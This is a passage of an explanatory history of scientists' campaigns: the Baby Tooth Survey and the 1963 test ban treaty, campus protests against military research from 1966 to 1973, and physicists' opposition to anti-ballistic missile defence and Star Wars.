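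The Missouri Encyclopedia gives a smaller figure, a thirty-fold increase since 1951, which the survey announced in 1963. Teeth that children lost that year had only about 13 times the 1951 level, so the announcement probably relied partly on other samples, such as the fetal bone that Rosenthal's laboratory was also measuring.

The survey is the clearest example among these campaigns of producing independent data as a tactic, but it depended on the government. The US Public Health Service paid for the dental school's laboratory with a $197,454 grant. It had also made the milk measurements that first alarmed St. Louis, which had the highest strontium-90 level of the five cities in the Service's 1958 report. The committee was independent of the AEC, which both developed the bombs and assured the public that the tests were safe. The committee's volunteers also did collecting that its booklet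 said would have been difficult for a professional research team.

### The dispute over health effects

In Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), Pauling estimates that each year of testing would probably kill about 15,000 people then alive, and that each large bomb test would kill 15,000 unborn children. But the Public Health Service calculated that a lifetime of drinking St. Louis milk would give a person only about a quarter of the safe exposure. Edward Teller, by then the best-known scientific defender of testing, compared the danger of worldwide fallout to that of being an ounce overweight.

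Some of this disagreement was about presentation. The same risk could be described as one in 200,000, which sounds negligible, or as 15,000 deaths among the roughly three billion people then alive. The scientific dispute was over whether very small doses did any harm. The Public Health Service assumed a threshold below which radiation was safe, while Pauling assumed that any dose did harm in proportion to its size.

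Most radiation regulators now use Pauling's assumption, partly as a precaution, because any effect of such small doses is too small to observe directly. The assumption came up again in the 1970s in arguments over radiation limits for reactors. The petition's warning about inherited defects has less support. Studies of children whose parents survived Hiroshima and Nagasaki, often after much larger doses, have found no clear increase in inherited disease. Later evidence also undermined the official reassurances. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that another isotope, iodine-131 from the Nevada tests, would cause between 10,000 and 75,000 extra cases of thyroid cancer in the United States.

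The survey measured the donors' exposure but never studied their health, as CounterPunch's otherwise admiring *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) acknowledges, so it could not settle whether fallout had harmed them. In 2011 two researchers reported that 12 donors who had died of cancer before the age of 50 had about twice as much strontium-90 in their teeth as donors who were still alive, but 12 deaths are too few to show much. Harvard researchers have since recruited 5,361 of the donors, but their *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site* concerns waste in a local creek and leaves the effect of fallout open.

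### From moratorium to treaty

The three nuclear powers first stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union had announced a halt that March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva concluded that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most violations of a ban. The next day, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. The Baby Tooth Survey did not begin until December and had no results until 1961, although the Missouri Encyclopedia says it probably played a part in Eisenhower's decision. Pauling's petition and the wider protests came early enough to influence the decision. *Nuclear Protest Movements*, an encyclopedia entry, judges that public outcry contributed substantially to the moratorium.

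Negotiations for a permanent ban then stalled over underground tests. New American data showed that seismologists had overestimated how well they could distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which the Soviet Union regarded as spying. In April 1959 Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which countries could detect from abroad, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks and atmospheric tests the following April.

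Western and Soviet scientists tried to solve the inspection problem at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings that began in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. At the London conference of September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors inside each country. Foreign experts could then collect the recordings without travelling freely around the country. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such "black boxes" on Soviet soil, along with two or three inspections a year. This is good evidence that an idea from Pugwash reached the top of the Soviet government. But the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a ban that included underground tests. The 1963 treaty left those tests out, so it did not require black boxes.

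Khrushchev accepted an atmospheric ban in July 1963, after refusing one for four years. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both him and Kennedy, and he was also quarrelling openly with China, which opposed the treaty and wanted its own bomb. These events explain the timing much better than anything American scientists did that year. Improvements in detection explain why an atmospheric ban was easier to agree on than a complete one.

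The campaign against fallout had more to do with why the United States wanted such a ban. In a televised address on 26 July 1963, Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty. One was freeing the world from fallout, and the others concerned international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and the arms race. CounterPunch quotes his warning about children with "cancer in their bones" and "leukemia in their blood". Politicians had by then been hearing about fallout for years from scientists and protest groups such as Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which had some 25,000 members.

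The evidence for the tooth survey's own influence is weaker. Louise Reiss's husband, also a physician, described the survey's findings at congressional hearings in 1963, before the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Their son remembers Kennedy calling to speak to his mother in the spring of 1962. If Kennedy did call, it did not stop him from resuming atmospheric tests that April.

Pauling received more credit. He won the Nobel Peace Prize, and *Linus Pauling* (Abrams 2000) quotes the chairman of the Nobel committee suggesting that the treaty would not have come when it did without Pauling. That probably overstates his role, since the *Lucky Dragon* and the government's own milk measurements would have made fallout a public issue anyway. Scientists such as Pauling and Commoner made the issue harder for officials to dismiss and probably helped bring about the 1958 moratorium.

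### Testing moves underground

The treaty allowed underground tests as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. To win over American military leaders, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme. The United States carried out 300 tests by the end of 1962, 47 in 1963, and 683 from 1964 until it stopped in 1992. The average rose from about 17 a year before 1963 to about 24 a year after it. *Uphold the nuclear weapons test moratorium* gives the total as 1,030, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health counts 215 of these as atmospheric. Testing had moved underground on a large scale, and Alvarez and Mangano (2022), who admire the tooth survey, concede that the treaty did not slow the nuclear buildup.

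The treaty helped keep the air cleaner. Strontium-90 in St. Louis milk fell by more than half between early 1964 and 1967. The decline began because the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped atmospheric testing at the end of 1962. The treaty kept them from resuming, as both had after the 1958 moratorium. France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

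The treaty also weakened the movement that had demanded it. Once fallout began to disappear from milk, many activists returned to private life, and others turned to the Vietnam War. The Committee for Nuclear Information took up other kinds of pollution and renamed itself the Committee for Environmental Information. A treaty that also banned underground tests did not open for signature until 1996, and the United States has signed but never ratified it.

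## Campus campaigns against weapons research, 1966 to 1973

By 1966, as the Vietnam War escalated, students and professors were asking what their universities did for the military. Much of the argument was about classified research, whose results scientists may share only with people who hold a security clearance. Over the next seven years, universities cancelled some secret contracts, banned classified work on campus and gave up two large research centres, though the work usually continued under new management.

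### Military research at MIT

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had about $95 million in Defense Department contracts in 1967, nearly half of it for classified work. By 1969, according to TIME's *Universities*, it received $108 million a year from the Pentagon, more than any other American university. Only $17 million of that paid for on-campus research, which was not secret. Most of the rest went to two off-campus laboratories over which MIT's administrators had almost no control. Lincoln Laboratory had developed a radar that could find Viet Cong fighters under jungle cover. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

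Charles Stark Draper, who founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, specialised in inertial guidance. Gyroscopes inside a missile measure changes in its direction and accelerometers measure changes in its speed, so the missile can track its position without an outside signal. According to the laboratory's own history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), earlier missiles had relied on radio commands, which an enemy could jam. By 1969 the laboratory was also working on guidance for missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Student critics feared that such weapons would let the United States destroy most Soviet missiles in a surprise attack.

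### The research stoppage of 4 March 1969

In the autumn of 1968, MIT students and Boston antiwar groups sheltered a soldier who had left his post. He was arrested after about a month, but the sanctuary led students to form the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), according to Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review of a book about the protest. SACC petitioned students and faculty to give up weapons research and planned a one-day research strike for 4 March 1969.

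The Science Action Coordinating Committee's *March Fourth Student Statement* asked scientists to stop work "not because your work is, in itself, objectionable", but to protest against the context in which they did it. The students also complained that the cost of the war had made the Pentagon less willing to pay for pure research, and that many graduates were ending up in military work instead.

Forty-seven professors founded the Union of Concerned Scientists to support the event, but they and the students soon disagreed about tactics. Once newspapers began reporting a "strike", many faculty members worried that it seemed aimed at their employer as much as at the government. The two groups agreed to divide the work. The Union persuaded the administration to endorse a day of talks about the responsibilities of science, and students could attend or strike as they chose.

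Eighteen other professors still objected to the stoppage in a *Public Statement* (Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues, 1969), arguing that it prejudged the questions the meetings were supposed to discuss. They said it also implied that MIT's research was antisocial, when most work on campus was either pure science or directed at problems such as pollution. They added that research was "not something to be turned on or off like a faucet".

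The stoppage spread to other campuses, but it does not seem to have ended any military project. One reporter called the day at Stanford "not much of a setback for the military-industrial complex". The stoppage's longest-lasting result was probably the Union of Concerned Scientists, which later opposed missile defence and challenged the safety of nuclear reactors.

### How MIT gave up the Instrumentation Laboratory

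SACC proposed that MIT keep its two military laboratories, take responsibility for what they did, and replace their war research with socially useful work. Students marched on the Instrumentation Laboratory in April, and MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a 22-person panel to review both laboratories.

The panel's advice was close to SACC's on ownership but milder on weapons. It recommended that the laboratories gradually take on domestic and social research, reduce their secret work, and refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a "grave national emergency". A standing committee of faculty, students and laboratory staff would advise Johnson on individual projects.

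The panel's disagreements showed how hard that would be. All its members thought Poseidon had moved too far beyond basic research for a university laboratory, but they disagreed about aircraft that could take off vertically. The majority defended that project because such aircraft might carry passengers between cities. TIME reported that the linguist Noam Chomsky, a leading critic of the war, thought the military would use them mainly to suppress uprisings abroad.

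In October 1969 the faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's plan. Johnson told the meeting that the laboratory would not renew its Polaris and Poseidon contract. He also warned that MIT might have to cut ties with both laboratories if it could not find enough civilian funding, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense*. The MIT Corporation, the university's governing body, decided to accept no new weapons development contracts, though it still allowed research with defence applications. Draper opposed the change and retired as director. "Why tear down what we've already built up?" he asked in The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*.

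Radicals thought the new policy was a sham. The November Action Coalition, an alliance of about 25 Boston-area groups, obtained a private memo to Johnson from Draper's successor, Charles Miller. Sternhell (1969) reported in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* that the coalition claimed the memo proved the plan to convert the laboratories was "nothing but a fraud". Miller strongly denied this.

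In early November, 375 demonstrators linked arms outside the building where the laboratory did its main work on multiple warheads, and kept employees out for about two hours. In *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab*, Sternhell described a biology professor pleading with them to leave because they had already closed the laboratory. They stayed, and between 200 and 300 police officers cleared the street within half an hour. Fifteen demonstrators reported injuries, none serious. The coalition had little support on campus, where the faculty had recently given Johnson a standing ovation for promising to call in the civil authorities against violence.

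MIT owned a laboratory that got half its budget, about $27 million a year, from the Pentagon but could no longer accept new weapons contracts. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the laboratory. The decision was based heavily on the October policy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory because, a vice president said, its research was "not so close to the hardware".

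The campaign very probably caused the divestment. According to Bunk, the administration seriously considered divesting only after students tried to storm the building in spring 1969. An MIT spokesman said in 1970 that student protests were partly responsible, and the laboratory's own history also attributes the divestment to the conflicts of those years. The 4 March talks probably mattered less than the disruption that followed.

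The campaign had much less effect on the missiles. The laboratory, renamed after Draper, became an independent nonprofit company on 1 July 1973. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reported that in 1980 a third of the company's directors had links to MIT, and that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. Protesters still picketed every Monday, but they no longer had a university president to pressure. By 1998 Draper had designed five generations of guidance systems for the Navy's submarine missiles. The company's *Navy Strategic Systems* describes it as prime contractor for the guidance of the current submarine missile, Trident II.

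Lincoln Laboratory also remained a military laboratory. In the 1980s much of its work came from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme, according to MIT News. MIT still manages the laboratory for the Defense Department, and the reference article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* gives its fiscal 2024 budget as $1 billion.

### Stanford bans classified research

The dispute at Stanford began in May 1966, when the university admitted that its electronics laboratories had spent eight years running a surveillance study for the CIA. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, gives the fullest account of what followed. About fifty students and faculty members picketed the administration, and a faculty subcommittee spent a year reviewing secret projects. The subcommittee found little evidence that the projects had damaged academic values and recommended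 few changes.

Frederick Terman, who had defended the contracts to Stanford's president, argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do secret work. He also pointed out that Harvard banned classified research on campus but let its professors do it elsewhere as consultants.

Students were also angry about the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that the university had founded in 1946. SRI had nearly failed while relying on commercial work before it turned to the military. By 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, while the university held $16.4 million. Its projects included work on chemical weapons and on counterinsurgency in Thailand.

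On 9 April 1969, radicals occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, the centre of classified work on campus. They set up a nursery in one laboratory and a bookshop in another, and used the print shop to publish exposés of the research done there. A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* includes their letter thanking the electronics manufacturers David Packard and Bill Hewlett for the gift of the laboratory. The protesters left after nine days, when the president threatened to suspend them.

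On 18 April about 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. The dean of engineering, hoping to head off harsher rules, announced that his school would accept no more classified contracts and would end its existing ones as soon as possible. On 24 April the academic senate effectively banned classified research on campus.

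The sit-in probably caused the ban, or at least brought it forward by years. The faculty had studied the same question at length in 1967 and left the policy largely unchanged, but it reversed itself within a week of the sit-in's end. The dean's explanation for his own decision shows that he was responding to pressure for restrictions.

About $2 million in contracts no longer qualified under the new rules. The Systems Techniques Laboratory, which did much of the secret work, had closed by the autumn. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others started their own business.

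SRI was leaving Stanford at the same time. A committee of students and faculty had offered three options. Most members wanted to sell the institute with binding limits on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. Others wanted to sell it for as much as possible and spend the money on something better. A radical minority wanted the university to take control and redirect the research.

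SRI's own employees opposed any limits on their contracts, and many favoured a complete break. On 13 May the trustees voted to separate SRI without restrictions, and so gave up the power the radicals had wanted them to use. Under the plan published in January 1970, SRI would pay 1 percent of its annual operating revenue for its independence, up to a total of $25 million.

Students could claim to have removed classified research from Stanford's campus, but they had also helped free SRI, a larger military contractor, from university control. SRI's Vietnam-related work might have continued anyway, since the trustees had shown little interest in stopping it, but after the separation students had no obvious way to influence it.

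### Smaller contracts, and universities that did not change

The campaign at the University of Pennsylvania won an earlier and clearer victory. The university's Spicerack and Summit projects, worth $1 million, assessed the effectiveness of chemical and biological weapons for the Pentagon. After a two-year dispute, some professors threatened to wear gas masks to the 1967 graduation ceremony, and the university cancelled the contracts.

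The work moved to a subsidiary of the consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton. Carlson's *Scholars and Secrecy* (1967) quoted a Pentagon official who regretted losing such an experienced group and thought it might take a year to get work of the same quality from another contractor. This is unusually direct evidence of a delay, though a short one. The official had some reason to exaggerate the harm, because he was arguing against further cancellations.

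In 1967, Columbia also moved its classified research to a new nonprofit, the Riverside Research Institute. New York University declined to renew a $44,000 contract for evaluating chemical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, the atomic scientists' old lobby, urged universities to refuse any funding that restricted publication.

Opposing secrecy made it easier to build a majority against these contracts, because professors who disagreed about Vietnam could agree that scholars should publish their findings. But a ban on classified research still allowed unclassified weapons research. Universities received $290 million in research and development contracts from the Defense Department in fiscal 1967, and only about $34 million of that involved classified projects, so such bans could have covered at most about 12 percent of the money.

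Many universities did even less. In September 1970 the Associated Press surveyed some 70 colleges, and The Battalion's *Defense research continues despite student protests* (1970) reported the results. Thirteen major universities that had faced protests over military research said they had not changed their policies. Four colleges had cut or ended such work in the previous couple of years, but only two did so directly because of protest. Ohio State officials said the main effect of the protests there had been to divert money from proposed social and ecological research to repairs and campus police.

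These answers came from administrators, who would not have wanted to admit that disruption worked. But the universities' policies were on record, so the finding that most had not changed is probably sound.

### The Wisconsin bombing

On 24 August 1970, four young men blew up a van full of explosives outside Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. Their target was the Army Mathematics Research Center, which the Army funded. The bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist working overnight on an experiment unconnected with the Army, and injured several other people. The Associated Press survey, published about two weeks later, listed Wisconsin among the universities that had not yielded to protesters.

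Many people in Madison later blamed the bombing for the collapse of mass protest there. It made the militants' case harder to defend, since they had killed a researcher who had nothing to do with the work they opposed. But the bombing cannot explain the movement's decline everywhere. Leslie describes most Stanford students and faculty as worn out by the autumn of 1969. After the invasion of Cambodia the following spring, a smaller group began breaking windows and throwing rocks, and later demonstrations attracted few people.

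The unrest also gave the military's supporters in Congress a reason to withhold defence research money from universities. In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee was considering denying it to universities that tolerated disruption, according to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970). Antiwar students and their opponents in Washington could therefore both favour ending Pentagon funding of campus research.

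### The Mansfield amendment

Congress had already restricted that money in late 1969. Section 203 of the military authorisation act for fiscal 1970 barred the Defense Department from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". It became known as the Mansfield amendment, after the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, although Senator J. William Fulbright had introduced it (Southwick, 1969, *New U.S. Law May Limit Harvard Defense Research*).

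The rule ended funding for research that was too far from military use, so in principle it cut pure science, such as the study of gravity, and spared weapons work, such as missile design. Some academics worried that if they defended their projects to the Pentagon as militarily relevant, they would then have to defend them to militant students.

Mansfield mainly argued that university science should not depend on the military. In Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970), he compared the $311 million that the Pentagon proposed to spend on academic research with the $277 million planned by the National Science Foundation, the main civilian agency for basic science. He wanted to cut the Pentagon's share to a quarter of the foundation's. Pentagon officials disputed his figures and argued that they needed direct contact with scientists to spot useful results early.

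A Pentagon letter suggested that the law would require no new kind of review. Mansfield was furious, and David Packard, the donor to Stanford's laboratory and by then deputy secretary of defense, promised to comply. In December, Packard ordered project managers to state the military purpose of every project in writing.

The review that followed was inconsistent. *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the Pentagon had given reviewers no common criteria. The Navy's first review disqualified 5 of 200 general physics projects, but its final review disqualified 47. The Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for long-range research, disqualified none of its projects. The Navy dropped a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors did not serve long enough to benefit. The Air Force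 dropped a study of violent social protest because it seemed more relevant to the State Department.

The services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. The disqualified projects due for money in fiscal 1970 would have received $8.8 million, about 2 percent of the research budget. The eventual loss was larger because many projects would have received money in later years too. Ordinary budget cuts had a larger immediate effect. Pentagon officials expected them to reduce funding for basic and applied research by 13 to 15 percent that year, and the Air Force said it used section 203 mainly to choose which programmes to cut.

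The amendment changed what some scientists did and who paid them. Robert Dicke's gravity group at Princeton, which had relied on the Navy, published its last paper acknowledging Navy support in 1972, according to *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* (2016). *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of a particle physicist, describes physics groups scrambling for replacement money from the National Science Foundation and the AEC. Researchers who moved to the AEC were still funded by a sponsor of nuclear weapons.

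Other projects only had to be described differently. In *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007), Gilford, a former head of the Navy's mathematics programme, recalls refusing to recommend any project without a statement of its military relevance, after which every project in her division had one. Stanford students examined about a hundred Pentagon contracts and found that professors described broad scientific questions while their sponsors described military applications for the same work. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research was, "like beauty", in the eye of the beholder.

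### What happened to the money

Congress soon weakened the amendment. The House voted to drop it in May 1970, and later legislation required only that research have, in the opinion of the secretary of defense, a "potential relationship" to a military function. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* (1981), written by antiwar scientists, complained that this wording by then let the Pentagon justify almost any research.

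Military funding for universities nevertheless fell steeply in the early 1970s. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) estimates that it dropped by nearly two-thirds by the middle of the decade and never fully recovered. The table combines this estimate with figures from Science for the People and two later series, Science and Engineering Indicators' *Federal obligations for academic research, by agency* and the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense obligations for science and engineering research and development*. The rows measure slightly different things, so they show the direction of change better than the exact amounts.

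| Period | Defense Department funding | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–66 to mid-1970s | All basic research, after inflation | Down nearly 50% | Science for the People |
| 1970 to mid-1970s | University research | Down nearly two-thirds | Gross and colleagues |
| About 1976 to 1979 | University research | Up nearly 70% | Science for the People |
| 1980 to 1984 | University research, in 2000 dollars | $590 million to $799 million | Science and Engineering Indicators |
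| 1990 to 2008 | University research, not adjusted for inflation | $721 million to $1,749 million | National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics |

Gross and colleagues also found that young scientists with Pentagon funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. Fewer new PhDs went into defence companies. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defence patents that drew on scientific research rose at first but declined over the long run. This decline is the best evidence that the retreat from campus eventually affected military technology. The cuts also reduced the number of PhDs and the amount of research that universities produced, which was a serious loss for anyone who wanted the same scientists to work on civilian problems.

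The protests probably helped bring about the cuts and the amendment by making military money at universities a public issue. Gross and colleagues attribute the cuts to political pressure, and the biography of Bardeen links the amendment to campus protests. But Mansfield's published arguments were about the balance between military and civilian agencies. He and Fulbright, a leading opponent of the war, also had their own political reasons to limit the Pentagon.

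The timing also weakens the case, because Pentagon support for basic research peaked in 1965–66, before most of the campus campaigns began. SACC students had noticed the decline by early 1969 and blamed it on the cost of the war, and perhaps on Project Hindsight, a Pentagon study that had questioned how much basic research contributed to weapons. The protests probably deepened a decline that would have happened anyway, but there is no good way to tell how much.

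### How long the bans lasted

Some restrictions on secrecy survived much longer than the Mansfield amendment. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002) reviewed MIT's policy after the September 11 attacks had renewed the government's interest in controlling scientific information. It recommended that the university continue to keep classified research off campus and that no student should need a security clearance to write a thesis. MIT could be strict because its professors could do secret work at Lincoln Laboratory.

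The University of Minnesota has had more trouble keeping its rules. In 1967 its regents approved a secret Air Force project over the objections of the new president, Malcolm Moos, who knew almost nothing about it. Newspapers then revealed that the project concerned methods of interrogating prisoners of war. The Air Force withdrew it, supposedly for lack of funds, and Moos promised a policy that would make a repeat very unlikely.

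By 1990 the university had a policy against secret research, but administrators still pursued a collaboration with the Army that involved chemical and biological warfare. Richard McGehee, then head of the mathematics department, refused to sign the proposal and resigned from the post in protest. He told the Minnesota Daily that administrators held an emergency meeting and changed the rules so they no longer needed his signature.

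The latest dispute concerns restricted research, which is broader than classified research and includes projects whose sponsors limit publication or exclude researchers from certain countries. Minnesota approved no more than one such project a year from 2010 to 2019, but has averaged about five a year since. University leaders identified national security as an area for growth in 2022 and planned an institute to attract defence money. Best of SNO's *Protests interrupt a years-long effort to secure additional defense dollars* describes opposition to the plan, and the university cancelled the institute's launch in 2025.

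That July, however, the university relaxed its rules on restricted research. It had sent every request for an exception to a faculty senate subcommittee, and its planners complained that the process discouraged researchers from applying. Administrators can now approve projects that exclude citizens of particular countries, and some that exclude everyone except American citizens and permanent residents. The full committee reviews only projects that forbid publication or bar all non-Americans.

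In March 2026, faculty members were still arguing about the change. McGehee said that secret research had no place at a university. Perry Leo, the head of aerospace engineering, welcomed defence money for basic research but worried that graduate students might not be able to publish their work or present their theses in public.

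## Physicists against missile defence, 1968 to 1988

American physicists campaigned against two plans to defend the United States from nuclear missiles. In the late 1960s, Presidents Johnson and Nixon wanted to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would fire nuclear-armed interceptors at incoming warheads. Physicists opposed it mainly through articles and testimony. In 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme nicknamed Star Wars. Physicists argued against that too, and from 1985 thousands of them also signed a pledge to refuse SDI money. The technical objections were much the same both times, so the two campaigns are unusually good for comparing tactics, although the politics had changed a great deal in between.

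### Private advice fails

The Army first proposed an ABM in November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. President Eisenhower had just brought outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. He followed their advice not to build the system, and President Kennedy later did the same. In 1965 President Johnson also refused, mainly because the system would cost $20 billion when he was already paying for the Vietnam War and his domestic programmes.

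In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) describe how the scientists then lost the argument. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, brought every past and present presidential science adviser and head of Pentagon research to see President Johnson. All of them advised against an anti-ballistic missile system except John Foster, the Pentagon's research director at the time. That September Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make the lack of a missile defence an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system called Sentinel, supposedly to defend against China's future missiles.

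Primack and von Hippel call Sentinel "a Republican-oriented system". Rathjens and Kaysen, writing decades later, also thought the decision "smacked of election-year domestic politics". In his announcement, McNamara argued at length against defending cities from a Soviet attack and cited the scientists in support. He did not mention that nearly all of them had also opposed the Chinese-oriented system.

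### Decoys and the cost of stopping them

Two of the government's advisers, Richard Garwin of IBM and Hans Bethe of Cornell, argued publicly against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) reports their argument that an attacker could overwhelm the system with decoys and other cheap countermeasures. They also thought the system would upset a fairly stable balance in which neither side dared to attack because the other could retaliate.

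Decoys work in space because there is no air to slow light objects down. A metal-coated balloon released beside a warhead follows the same path and can look much the same on radar. The balloon falls behind once it reaches the atmosphere, but by then the defenders have only a minute or so to fire.

An invented example shows why this makes defence expensive. Suppose an attacker has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and adds nine balloons to each missile at $50,000 a balloon. The balloons cost $45 million, and the defenders now see 1,000 objects. If they have 300 interceptors and every one hits its target, they will destroy 30 of the 100 warheads on average. To fire at every object, they need another 700 interceptors, which at $1 million each cost $700 million, more than 15 times what the attacker spent on balloons.

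The real ratio depended on how well radars could tell a balloon from a warhead, which was the main technical uncertainty. But the attacker could design its decoys after the defence was in place. Marvin Goldberger, another government adviser, later made this point about China, whose engineers would know exactly how the American system worked.

### Scientists testify in public

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on the ABM but called no opponents. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, then set up a special subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee. In March 1969 Bethe and several former top advisers testified there against Sentinel. They raised technical and strategic objections, but the debate came to focus on the technical ones, which opponents hoped would persuade senators of any political outlook.

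Nixon, by now president, announced a modified system called Safeguard on 14 March. It was meant mainly to protect American missile bases and secondarily to defend cities against China. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) publicly opposed it within a week.

The administration tried to find scientists of its own. When Fulbright challenged Melvin Laird, the new secretary of defense, to name independent experts who supported Safeguard, Laird sent a list of eight. Gore invited four and three came. None tried to rebut the technical objections. Two, including Edward Teller, supported Safeguard mainly as a step towards the large anti-Soviet system that Nixon had just rejected.

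Laird's deputy, David Packard, fared worse. Asked which outsiders he had consulted, he named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought Safeguard was a mistake.

In 1970 Foster told the subcommittee that a panel which included sceptics had concluded that the equipment "will do the job". Goldberger and Sidney Drell, both members of the panel, wrote to Gore to deny it. The panel's report, which the Pentagon released that July, said that a more cost-effective system could be designed to protect the missile bases, and recorded no consensus about defending against China.

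These exchanges are good evidence that the scientists mattered, because officials who could have ignored them looked for rival experts and misrepresented the advice they had received. But the exchanges do not show how many senators changed their minds.

### Bombs in the back yard

People in the suburbs had a more immediate complaint, because the Army planned to put Sentinel's nuclear-armed interceptors near the cities they were meant to protect. *Sentinel in the Backyard* (Selk, 1969) described test drilling at five possible sites around Chicago, including one in the village of Westchester. A physicist at nearby Argonne National Laboratory had noticed the drilling and tipped off the newspapers.

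Opposition spread quickly. In Reading, Massachusetts, the Army had found no organised resistance in September 1968 or in a review of letters to Congress the following January. That had changed by the time it held a public meeting there on 29 January, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Sidney Yates of Illinois listed protests in Chicago, Detroit, Seattle and Los Angeles. Time's *The ABM* named the choice of suburban sites as one reason a weapon discussed for years was suddenly controversial.

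Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, which Primack and von Hippel consider an obvious response to opposition in the suburbs. This was the campaign's clearest effect. Most residents were presumably more worried about a nuclear warhead nearby than about decoys, but they often learned of the Army's plans from scientists.

### The Senate vote and the treaty

Once the sites had moved, the suburbs had much less reason to object. The Senate nevertheless split evenly over Safeguard that summer, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie to authorise the first two sites. The opponents benefited from concern about cost and distrust of the Pentagon after several years of war in Vietnam, as well as from suburban anger. In the 1970 hearings Fulbright listed recent weapons that had run billions of dollars over budget or performed far below specification. Still, the scientists gave doubtful senators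 a respectable reason to vote against a president on a weapon.

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty. It limited each country to two sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, which ruled out a nationwide defence. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The American site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in October 1975. Congress almost immediately voted to close it, and the Army shut it down within months.

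Both sides in the Safeguard debate could claim credit for the treaty. Supporters had argued that the Soviet Union would not limit its defences unless the United States had a system to trade away. Opponents had warned that expanding Safeguard would endanger the talks. The supporters have a point, because a government rarely wins concessions for a programme it has already cancelled. But the treaty's main idea, that defending cities would only prompt the other side to build more missiles, was the one the scientists had pressed on presidents for years. Nixon had accepted it by March 1969, when he said that trying to defend the population against a Soviet attack would start a race the United States could not win.

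The scientists probably helped to get the treaty in two ways. They had persuaded officials such as McNamara that defending cities was futile, and they had made Safeguard so unpopular in the Senate that its expansion was in doubt, which made the system easier to give up. They could not have done the second alone, since the ABM fight, according to Primack and von Hippel, needed large numbers of active citizens. Primack and von Hippel, who wanted more scientists to go public, also concluded that public activity had mattered far more than confidential advice in every controversy they studied.

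Garwin lobbied senators against the ABM while still an adviser, and then testified against Nixon's plan for a supersonic airliner. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, thought that advisers who could not support a president's policies should resign. Nixon abolished the Science Advisory Committee in 1973. Bridger attributes this to the advisers' public opposition, and describes the committee's replacement as much weaker and more dependent on people from military and industrial work. When Reagan proposed his own missile defence ten years later, physicists had no comparable group in the White House through which to object.

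### The pledge against Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme studied lasers, particle beams and other ways of destroying missiles in flight, and the computers needed to direct these defences. Its planned budget was $26 billion over five years.

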